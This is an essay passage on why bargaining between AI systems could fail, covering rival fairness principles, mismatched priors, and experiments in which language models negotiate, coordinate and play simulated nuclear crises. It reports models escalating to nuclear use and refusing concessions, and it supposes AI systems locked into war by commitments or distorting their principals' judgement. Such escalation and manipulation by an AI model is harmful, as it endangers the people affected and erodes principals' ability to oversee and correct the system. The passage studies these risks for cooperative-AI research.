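People who hold different ideas of fairness can clash even when neither is trying to take advantage. In Bach or Stravinsky (called Battle of the Sexes in older texts), two friends are choosing a concert. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together to either concert than go alone. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a lopsided version of the game. If both choose Bach, the Bach lover gets 4 and the Stravinsky lover gets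 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives a more equal split and leaves the worse-off friend with more. Both outcomes are efficient, and a decent person could defend either. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, the friends could toss a coin, which favours neither of them and doesn't reduce the total. This is the right choice by every impartial standard, so a dispute is much less likely. Impartiality also rules out some proposals in lopsided games. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, only someone partial to the second player would argue for 1 and 11.

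In the concert example, which concert each of the two standards favours depends on how we measure the payoffs. Suppose we multiply all the Stravinsky lover's payoffs by four, which doesn't change what she prefers. Bach is then worth 4 to each friend, while Stravinsky is worth 8 to her and 2 to her friend. Stravinsky now gives the larger total, and Bach the more equal split. Anyone who applies either standard therefore needs a way to compare one party's gains with another's, and two AI systems with very different goals may have no agreed way to do this.

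Economists have proposed solutions that avoid such comparisons. The Nash bargaining solution (1950) is the settlement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (1975) gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the concert game, both solutions are a coin toss between the concerts, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

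They differ in other cases. Suppose A and B are dividing 90 square kilometres, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each square kilometre is worth 1 to either of them, but B can use only 45. The Nash solution gives each 45, because 45 × 45 is the largest possible product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 60 and B 30. A's best possible result is 90 and B's is 45, so each gets two thirds of its best.

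| Solution | A's share | B's share | Product | A's share of its best | B's share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

B can defend 45–45 by arguing that its limited use for land only rules out settlements that would have given B more than half, and nobody was proposing those. A can answer that B would get everything it could want while A would get half of what it wanted. Many people find the principles behind both arguments attractive. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the two solutions differ in the fifth of their axioms, the basic conditions from which theorists derive them. Nash's solution requires that removing options nobody would have chosen does not change the outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces this with a requirement that new options never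 leave either party worse off, as long as they do not change the most that either could get.

If A demands 60 square kilometres because it follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B demands 45 because it follows Nash, they are asking for 105 out of 90. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that make this mistake. Each resolves to punish anyone who bullies it, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above Kalai-Smorodinsky. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war. If A and B swapped principles, A would ask for only 45 and B for 30, so they would have peace and leave 15 square kilometres unclaimed. Whether they clash therefore depends on who holds which principle, as well as on the principles being different.

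Designers of much simpler systems already have to choose between ideas of fairness. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares four bargaining solutions for two self-interested agents that can shorten their journeys by cooperating, and treats fairness as dependent on context.

### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists both different notions of fairness and incompatible models and beliefs as challenges for cooperation. Fearon held that rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds of a war. That is true if they also start with the same priors, the probabilities they assign before they see the evidence. Parties with different priors can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree.

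Suppose B mobilises its troops to show that it is resolute. A resolute government would certainly mobilise in this situation, and a bluffing one would do so half the time. A initially saw only a 10% chance that B was resolute, and the mobilisation raises this to about 18%. B assumes that A started at 50%, so it thinks A now puts the chance at 67%. B therefore believes that its warning has probably worked, while A thinks B is probably bluffing, even though both updated their beliefs correctly. If B had known A's prior, it could have sent a stronger signal.

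Torges calls this the prior selection problem. The standard solution for games with private information assumes that the players know each other's priors, but many priors are reasonable, and individual rationality does not determine which to use. A machine-learning system's priors might depend on the random numbers used to initialize it or on the opponents it happened to meet in training. More evidence would often bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this will always be enough, because the available data may fit many models of another agent, especially one that has reasons to hide what it is like.

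### Agents that learned apart

People brought up in different places seem to learn different standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have also found that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own. He considers this finding weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could also explain it.

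Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on artificial agents in 2021, using small learning systems that predate today's AI agents. To model two companies that train bargaining systems separately and then release them into the same world, they trained pairs of agents together, then made agents from different training runs play each other. One learning method led independently trained agents to cooperate reliably in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is a single obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, agents trained with the same method settled on one concert in some runs and the other concert in others, so agents from different runs often failed to meet. Nobody had given the agents rival principles, so chance differences in training were enough to cause these failures.

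In a second experiment, each agent followed an explicit norm and punished a partner that seemed to be cheating. Two players moved around a grid and collected coins. They earned the largest total by always picking up a shared coin together, but this benefited one of them more. Under one norm, agents aimed to maximise the total. Under the other, they aimed to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality, which in practice let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. Some agents could switch between the norms. A score of 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the two norms, and 0 meant complete failure.

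| One player's norm | Other player: largest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One of the two pairings of rival norms scored only 0.12. The researchers found that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to follow another impartial norm for cheating, and punished it. The same two norms scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. A likely reason is that two players with different norms have nothing to fight about if the advantaged player is willing to share and the disadvantaged player doesn't insist on it, which is also how A and B avoided conflict when they swapped principles.

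Agents that could follow either norm did much better, because when they noticed that a partner was following a different norm, they could choose again instead of punishing it. Failure occurred only when two agents had no norm in common. But if one agent accepts both norms and its partner accepts only one, they will end up following the partner's norm. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental. In the concert game, suppose a Bach lover insists on the largest total and a Stravinsky lover insists on equality. If the Bach lover could get more than 2 from a partner who followed the equality norm, she would have a reason to break that norm, so it would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the Stravinsky lover can get no more than 1. At best, then, they get 2 and 1, which leaves one of them worse off than at either concert and neither better off. To do better, at least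 one of them has to be willing to compromise, and a partner can exploit that.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it would be. The agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of norms and the switching procedure by hand. In the concert game, they also discarded training runs in which agents that were meant to maximise the total instead learned to choose the equal outcome. This made the comparison of the two norms cleaner, but real developers might end up with less consistent agents.

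Researchers have since tested language models, which might be expected to pick up common conventions from the human writing they learn from, but the results vary widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models played Battle of the Sexes repeatedly. All of them improved over the rounds, but by the end Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated, while Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, where people typically take turns. Prompting the model differently helped. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models that could communicate coordinated less in this game than models that could not, although this part of the study had relatively few runs.

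The largest of these experiments is also the closest to the case of separate developers. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games, including games against other companies' models. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. When models from different companies each named the share they wanted of a prize, their demands clustered between 32% and 51%. Most pairs of average demands in that range add up to less than the whole, so excessive demands were not the usual problem. The companies' models differed far more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Cooperation also changed between generations, as OpenAI's smaller models became much less cooperative and Google's became much more so. A developer that had made its system compatible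 with a rival's might therefore have to recheck compatibility after every release.

The failures in these games may not all be clashes of principle. A model that always picks its own favourite may have a different idea of fairness, or none. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that fairness is central to the reasoning models write out, which is some evidence that it matters to how they play. But that result depends on the prompt and the model, and we can infer little from modest demands over small sums of imaginary money about what a system would insist on if it were bargaining for a government.

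### Agreeing on a rule

Torges argues that the natural remedy of settling on a rule of fairness before bargaining is itself a bargaining problem, because every rule favours somebody. Choosing a rule for choosing rules raises the same difficulty, so he concludes that there are incompatibility problems "all the way down". He uses this to argue against leaving the matter to wiser future AI systems. Their developers may also have locked in strong preferences about bargaining before the systems become wise.

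The division of 90 square kilometres can test the argument. A wants the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B wants Nash, so they now disagree about where to settle between 60–30 and 45–45. If each side applies its own principle to this smaller dispute, Nash still gives 45–45, but Kalai-Smorodinsky now gives about 51–39, because the most A can hope for has dropped from 90 to 60. The gap has shrunk from 15 square kilometres to about 6, and another round would reduce it to 3. In this case, each move up a level shrinks the disagreement, but all the movement is towards B's principle. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to reject the procedure and propose another, and the two sides are then bargaining over procedures.

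So Torges is right that no procedure is guaranteed to end the dispute, but it does not follow that most disputes will end in conflict. The regress stops as soon as both parties accept something at any level, perhaps because they are tired of arguing or because the remaining difference is too small to fight over. It is also less of a problem when nobody can tell whom a rule will favour. Torges also points out that if one friend is already at the Bach concert, the other does best to join her. A commitment that the other side sees in time can therefore prevent a conflict, even if the terms are one-sided.

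The more optimistic view is that sufficiently reasonable agents would look for and find principles they could all accept. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives this some support by suggesting that the most plausible solutions to bargaining problems, at least those that are easy to find, have probably been discovered already. If so, advanced agents might have only a few solutions to choose from. But two were enough to set A and B at odds, and both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions have survived decades of scrutiny. Agents might still reach agreement if they were willing to accept a principle they consider second best, but Torges doubts that training will reliably produce this willingness. It depends as much on what an agent wants as on how well it reasons, so greater intelligence alone may not supply it. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements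 partly because they do not require agreement on what is fair.

If a system accepted any efficient offer, disagreement about fairness could never lead it into war. In the territorial dispute with the more destructive war, it would accept even a 100–0 division that left it with nothing. But anyone who knew its policy would offer it nothing. Torges thinks developers would refuse to build a system that others could exploit so easily, and he points out that bargaining could still fail with any less accommodating system.

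Some current AI systems are quite accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while agents programmed to maximise their gains often refused. Language models may become less accommodating if developers find that accepting most offers loses their customers money. In the simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), one type of player won its preferred outcome in Battle of the Sexes against every opponent that learned from experience. When two players of that type met, each held out for its own preferred outcome and both got nothing.

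## When a failed bargain becomes a catastrophe

Most failed bargains do limited harm. A strike costs the company and its workers money, and then they go back to negotiating. The argument that a failure between advanced AI systems, or between states that use them, could be a catastrophe needs four premises:

1. Several actors hold comparable power.
2. Their means of conflict are so destructive, or their commitments so binding, that they cannot return to the table after a failure.
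3. Greater capability does not remove every cause of failure.
4. AI systems that do what their principals want can still fail to agree with one another.

The first three are enough to make a catastrophe possible. The fourth is there to answer people who think that solving intent alignment would solve the problem. If AI systems turn out not to be aligned, the danger doesn't depend on the fourth.

All four premises have to be true of the same actors at the same time, so they are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it, would give all four together about 41%. Even if all four were true, we could conclude only that a catastrophe could happen, and we still wouldn't know how often bargains would fail.

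### How equal the rivals need to be

If one actor became strong enough to ignore all the others, it would not need to bargain. This is a real possibility, for instance if one developer's systems improved themselves much faster than anyone else's. The result might be terrible for everyone else, but it would be one-sided conquest rather than a failed bargain.

But the premise requires less equality than it seems to. Suppose A is certain to win, as in the earlier example of conquest, but the war would now do 60 worth of damage to each side, because B can sabotage A's power stations before it falls. A expects 40 from war and B expects −60, so both would prefer any division that gives A more than 40. Bargaining can therefore fail disastrously even when one side has no chance of winning, provided that side can do enough damage.

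Even if one actor eventually wins, the years before that could be dangerous, because the prospect of its dominance gives rivals a reason to attack. Clifton also considers AI civilisations dealing with one another in the far future, so there could again be several powerful actors long after one had won on Earth. That is much more speculative than rivalry between today's states and companies.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that software is easy to copy, so developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of instances. This makes a world with many AI agents likely. But a million copies that all serve one government are a single party to a bargain, so we can infer little from the number of agents about how many centres of power there will be.

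### When there is no second attempt

A bargaining failure can be final because the conflict destroys the parties or whatever they were bargaining over. It can also be final because the parties survive but cannot change their minds, like Kokotajlo's two AI systems whose commitments lock them into war. Clifton adds the case of an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Strictly speaking, this is deadlock, and Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder versions, such as a taste for risk, would still shrink the bargaining range and make other causes of conflict more dangerous.

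Small risks add up when a failure is irreversible. If such a failure has a 1% chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. Speed also makes recovery harder. Hammond and colleagues worry that AI systems in military command, whether they only advise or also decide, could rapidly escalate a dispute without anyone intending it. They add that reliable systems might be better than people at weighing large amounts of information and judging their own uncertainty.

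The best reason to doubt that such failures are likely is that dangerous rivals often learn to coexist, since the prospect of ruin gives both sides a reason to be careful. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that in 80 years of nuclear weapons no great power has used one in a crisis with another. If the risk had been 5% a year, the probability of 80 years without such use would have been less than 2%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. It is much weaker evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which would have produced the same record 45% of the time. Payne adds that the record may suffer from survivorship bias, since we can only study crises that ended without nuclear use.

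Nuclear rivals have also been able to revise their demands. Khrushchev changed his terms overnight in October 1962, and Kennedy found a secret way to meet them. Two systems bound to their opening demands could not have adjusted this way, so the nuclear record is a better guide to the effects of destructive weapons than of binding commitments.

### What greater capability could fix

Advanced AI systems might be able to do things no government can, and so avoid wars that both sides would regret. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examine this hope in their series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

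One remedy is for each side to let its rival inspect it. In the earlier example, A did not know whether a war would cost B 5 or 35, and B's word could not settle the matter. If B could prove its cost, the low-cost B would do so, because A would then demand 65 instead of 95. If B offered no proof, A would conclude that its cost was 35 and demand 95, which the high-cost B would accept. A would learn B's cost either way, and there would be no war.

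This doesn't work if the proof also gives away something else, as Japan's would have in 1904. Clifton suggests that AI systems in this position could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report only what the two sides needed for a bargain, such as the odds that each would win. The sides could promise in advance to accept the result of a lottery with those odds and not to exploit any secret they learned, and then hold the lottery. Clifton says that an efficient equilibrium always exists for parties who can disclose information on such conditions and make binding commitments.

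The other remedy deals with broken promises. B, the rising power in the earlier example, could not credibly promise to share the future prize. But A and B could jointly build a successor, a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and hand their power over to it. There would then be no independent B to break the promise, and both sides would do better than if they fought. Each side would still have to check that the successor had the agreed goal, and neither would want to hand over its power first.

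Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might fight despite these remedies. The first is strategic pressure early in the development of AGI. A system that is opaque to its rivals might be able to design a more transparent successor, but if the work is slow and difficult, it could fall decisively behind a rival that doesn't do the same. Both systems might prefer mutual transparency but not start the work for fear of losing ground.

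Early systems might also gain the ability to destroy before the ability to cooperate. They might be able to start a devastating conflict before they can design a complete successor, examine an opponent's inner workings, or understand their own reasoning well enough to foresee a clash. They would then handle secrets and broken promises little better than human governments do.

Finally, verification might take too many resources, however capable the systems are. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that rivals could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of how it would act in different situations. They might also struggle to confirm that the other side had disclosed its real information. This problem seems the least worrying of the three, because rivals often need only rough knowledge. A had to find out whether B's cost was closer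 to 5 or to 35, and an imprecise inspection could have been enough for that.

Early pressure and the order in which abilities arrive are problems of a transition that might be short. But if a failure during the transition is irreversible, better tools will come too late. Partial progress could even make matters worse because, as Clifton warns, actors whose commitments become more believable may make more threats and end up carrying out more of them. Incompatible commitments would remain a danger in any case.

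Hammond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though not independently, since Clifton is a co-author. They expect AI to help settle some disputes by searching through more possible deals, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. But they think more capable systems could also create harder cooperation problems, much as adults can stop children fighting but still fight among themselves. They use "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient when interests partly diverge, which includes many losses too small to count as bargaining failure. Their claim that conflict will persist is therefore easier to defend than a claim that catastrophic conflict will persist.

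The premise is only that some cause of failure will remain, which is easy to accept. It is harder to estimate how much of the risk would remain, which depends largely on whether the tools for cooperation are ready in time.

### When aligned systems fight

A war between two aligned AI systems might be what their principals wanted. If a government tells its system to conquer a neighbour and the system obeys, intent alignment has worked, and the problem is the government's motives. Clifton and colleagues set such cases aside and focus on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection. They judge endorsement from the principal's point of view at the time of deployment, so that a principal who comes to approve of a war only because the system gradually distorted his judgement doesn't count as endorsing it. They acknowledge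 that the definition is vague.

Aligned systems can end up in an unendorsed conflict only if two things go wrong. At least one system must lack some ability it needs for cooperation or have misunderstood what its principal wants, and consulting the principal must fail to prevent the conflict. Intent alignment is therefore enough to avoid such conflicts if the systems bargain well and understand their principals, or if they ask before doing anything irreversible and the principals can stop them from making a mistake.

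This is a strong reason for optimism, since an aligned system ought to check with its principal before starting a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the series, considers how consultation could fail if an earlier decision had locked in a system that cannot disclose information or make credible promises. Suppose B's developers chose a design that no rival can inspect. In a later crisis, A's system asks its principals whether to demand 95, and they approve because it is their best choice given what they know. B turns out to be the low-cost type, and they fight. A's system consulted its principals and did what they wanted, but by then nobody could undo the design choice that had prevented A from learning B's type.

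Systems might also unintentionally corrupt their principals' preferences, so that the principals give answers they would not have given earlier. Or a catastrophe might leave the principals unable to intervene while a system acts on a misunderstanding. The system might misjudge how bad its principals would consider a particular war, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargain. For example, leaders may complain bitterly about an unfair border without being willing to die for a fairer one.

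Some research on bargaining could be left to future AI systems, which could do it much faster than people can today if they are aligned and good at research. Clifton and colleagues accept this and would leave them the questions that can wait, giving priority now to decisions that might become irreversible. The researchers also accept that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict between AI systems. Torges was right that alignment does not guarantee agreement between principals with different goals, but it would give them a chance to veto a war if they had time to use it.

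### How current AI systems bargain

Today's language models usually reach ordinary commercial deals when both sides can gain. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell goods on behalf of about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained over prices with a simulated trader whose limit, urgency and attitude were hidden. Leading models almost always made a deal when one was possible, though they differed in how much they gained from it and how well they read the other side. The trader was a program with fixed rules, so these results are weaker evidence about what happens when two models both adapt.

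Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied that case in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, so private information rarely caused a complete failure. But they took nearly three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how much the researchers assumed waiting reduced them. The high rate of agreement depended on being able to try again after a rejection, which is impossible in the catastrophic cases.

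The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the most capable group never did. This supports the hope that ability reduces failure, at least when the task is to find a profitable deal and the instructions already explain the payoffs.

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether telling agents more about each other helps. They told ten models to maximise their own gains in three kinds of market, with copies of the same model on both sides. In some runs the agents learned only roughly what the others wanted, such as how they ranked the goods, and in other runs they learned the exact values. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that four of the models achieved.

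| Market | Model | Rough information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction most closely resembles two countries making clashing demands. Three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time and cannot revise it. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. When the agents knew exactly how much the others could concede, they made greedier demands, and profitable trades fell through. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, lost more than a third of the available gains this way.

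In two-party bargaining over a single price, exact information reduced Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok's drop is weaker evidence of failure because the low score could reflect unequal deals. An equal division scores 1 and no deal scores 0, but a deal that gave one side about 96% of the gains would also score 0.17. These results are a reason not to assume that openness always helps. They don't refute Clifton's proposal, in which each side discloses its secrets only after the other has promised to accept a particular kind of settlement.

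Understanding a rival may not be enough either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate over several issues and told them what the other side valued. The models represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better results. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

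Some of the worst results come from older models. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on road rules under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules under which they pull over to the left. The two versions had the same goal, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the untrained versions. Their report also describes a 2024 experiment in which 15 models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. These results show how failures can arise, but they are weak evidence about the models people use now.

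### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with higher imagined stakes have had more alarming results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models each played eight countries over two simulated weeks, and all five were prone to escalate suddenly.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After an opponent made a nuclear threat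 or attack, models backed down only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the whole explanation. If they are, the result fits Clifton's worry about strategic pressure, because a model that looked restrained without a deadline became aggressive when defeat was near.

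These games are still poor evidence about bargaining failure. The states were fictional, every game ended with a winner, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that refuses to concede in such a game may just be trying to win. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of them a rule that simulated accidents had turned a less extreme choice into a full strategic strike. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

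A much larger test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers.

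The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, in which the two players together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons, 45% of such games would include nuclear use. That is still far below Payne's 95%, so the back-and-forth of a crisis, or the way Payne set up the games, probably made the models more likely to use nuclear weapons.

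Jensen and colleagues also found that when they asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to do. Their questions were multiple choice, with no opponent to respond, so they measured a model's first recommendation, not whether two models could find a way out of a crisis.

These experiments do not show that powerful actors would fail to reach agreement as the models did in the laboratory. The models had nothing of their own at stake, and developers might train a system for diplomacy quite differently from one that plays a game. The successes may not carry over either, since selling a product over several rounds is very different from settling a dispute in which one mistake is final. None of the experiments let agents inspect copies of each other, build a joint successor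 or bind themselves irrevocably, so they did not test the abilities that hopes and fears about advanced AI mostly depend on.

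## How suffering risks differ from extinction risks

If a failed bargain led to catastrophe, everyone might die, or a great many beings might live on in misery. The term "existential risk" makes these outcomes easy to confuse. Bostrom (2002) introduced the broad definition in *Existential Risks*, which covers lost potential as well as extinction, but other writers have often used the term as if it meant extinction alone. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor find it unfortunate that the broad definition groups vast suffering with extinction, since many value systems would agree that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. They therefore treat risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, as a separate category.

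### How much suffering makes an s-risk

Althaus and Gloor define an s-risk in terms of "cosmically significant" suffering, where "significant" means significant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future. They count only suffering that our actions could affect, so suffering in a galaxy that nobody from Earth can ever reach doesn't raise the threshold.

A rival definition, from Daniel's (2017) conference talk *S-risks*, requires severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all past suffering on Earth. *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the risks in much the same way.

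An event can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history counts as one unit, and we expect the future to contain a million units because its population will be enormous. An event that added 100 units would cause a hundred times as much suffering as all of history, so it would meet the rival definition. But it would increase expected suffering by only 0.01%, which Althaus and Gloor would hardly call significant. Now suppose we expect only 0.01 units, because our descendants will probably abolish most suffering. An event that added 0.05 units would add five times as much suffering as we expected, so it would meet Althaus and Gloor's definition, but it would not meet the rival one because it would equal only a twentieth of past suffering.

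Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, an optimist and a pessimist can agree on what an event would do and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. The rival definition avoids this by measuring against past suffering, but nobody knows how much of that there has been. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the threshold is far higher if it also counts the suffering of animals, which have been dying of hunger, disease and predation for hundreds of millions of years.

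People also use the term more narrowly, for outcomes worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could easily contain vastly more suffering than the past, because many more individuals may exist, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, likewise judges the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. By contrast, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions, and an estimate of the probability of "an s-risk" is hard to interpret without knowing how much suffering the term is meant to cover.

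### Scope and severity

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. His 2002 grid had six boxes, with existential risks in the worst one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in 2013, has a finer grid, in which a risk is existential if it is at least crushing and at least pan-generational. A crushing risk causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations.

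He mentioned in a note that both scales could be extended, but he did not explore the idea. A disaster would have cosmic scope if it also destroyed the potential of our part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Its severity would be "hellish" if it put people in a state much worse than death, which is possible under some theories of value. Daniel used both extensions and put s-risks in the corner of the grid where scope is cosmic and severity is hellish.

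| Scope | Endurable | Crushing | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | Torture for the rest of one's life |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide | – |
| Pan-generational | – | Existential risk | Existential risk |
| Cosmic | – | Existential risk | S-risk, as the worst kind of existential risk |

The grid helps readers see that a catastrophe can be worse than death for those it affects. It is less useful for defining s-risks, because Bostrom measures scope by the share of the population a disaster reaches, while an s-risk depends on the total amount of suffering. In a large enough population, a tiny share can still be an astronomical number of beings. Daniel later revised his talk to allow that some s-risks may not be existential risks.

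### Sorting the hard cases

| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering on the scale of an s-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies quickly and painlessly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small population lives on in permanent misery | No | Yes | Only if it lasts long enough |
| A surviving civilisation runs vast numbers of suffering minds | No | Depends on what else it contains | Yes |
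| 10²⁵ unhappy beings exist alongside 10³⁵ happy ones | No | No, for most views | Yes |
| An AI system kills everyone, then creates vast numbers of suffering minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tyranny rules the world for ten years, then falls | No | No | No |

Painless extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe that is not an s-risk. In 2002 Bostrom would not have called extinction a disaster if existence really were worse than non-existence. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would judge relatively benign.

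The small, miserable population is also Bostrom's example. He imagines a few people scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused, and he says almost everyone would agree this would be an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it. The amount of suffering depends mainly on how long it lasts. If a million people are alive at any time and each lives for 50 years, there would be 20 billion miserable lives over a million years, fewer than the number of people who have already lived. Over a billion years there would be 20 trillion, about 200 times the number who have already lived. So the same society could fall short of the rival definition if it lasted a million years but, if we leave animals out of the comparison, easily meet it if it lasted a billion.

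A civilisation that runs enough suffering minds meets every definition of an s-risk. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe is partly a moral question. Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for that much suffering would say humanity had ruined it. Bostrom accepts that his concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative, so he has no neutral way to settle the disagreement.

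Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference with a future of 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy beings are only one in ten billion, which would be less than one person in today's world, but they are about 100 trillion times as numerous as all the people who have ever lived. Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if those beings had been happy too.

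The example easily passes the rival test, but it less clearly meets their own definition. If there were a 1% chance of a future with 10³⁵ unhappy beings, the expected number would be 10³³, and the example's 10²⁵ is only a hundred-millionth of that. The example therefore counts as significant only if we are fairly confident that nothing much worse will happen.

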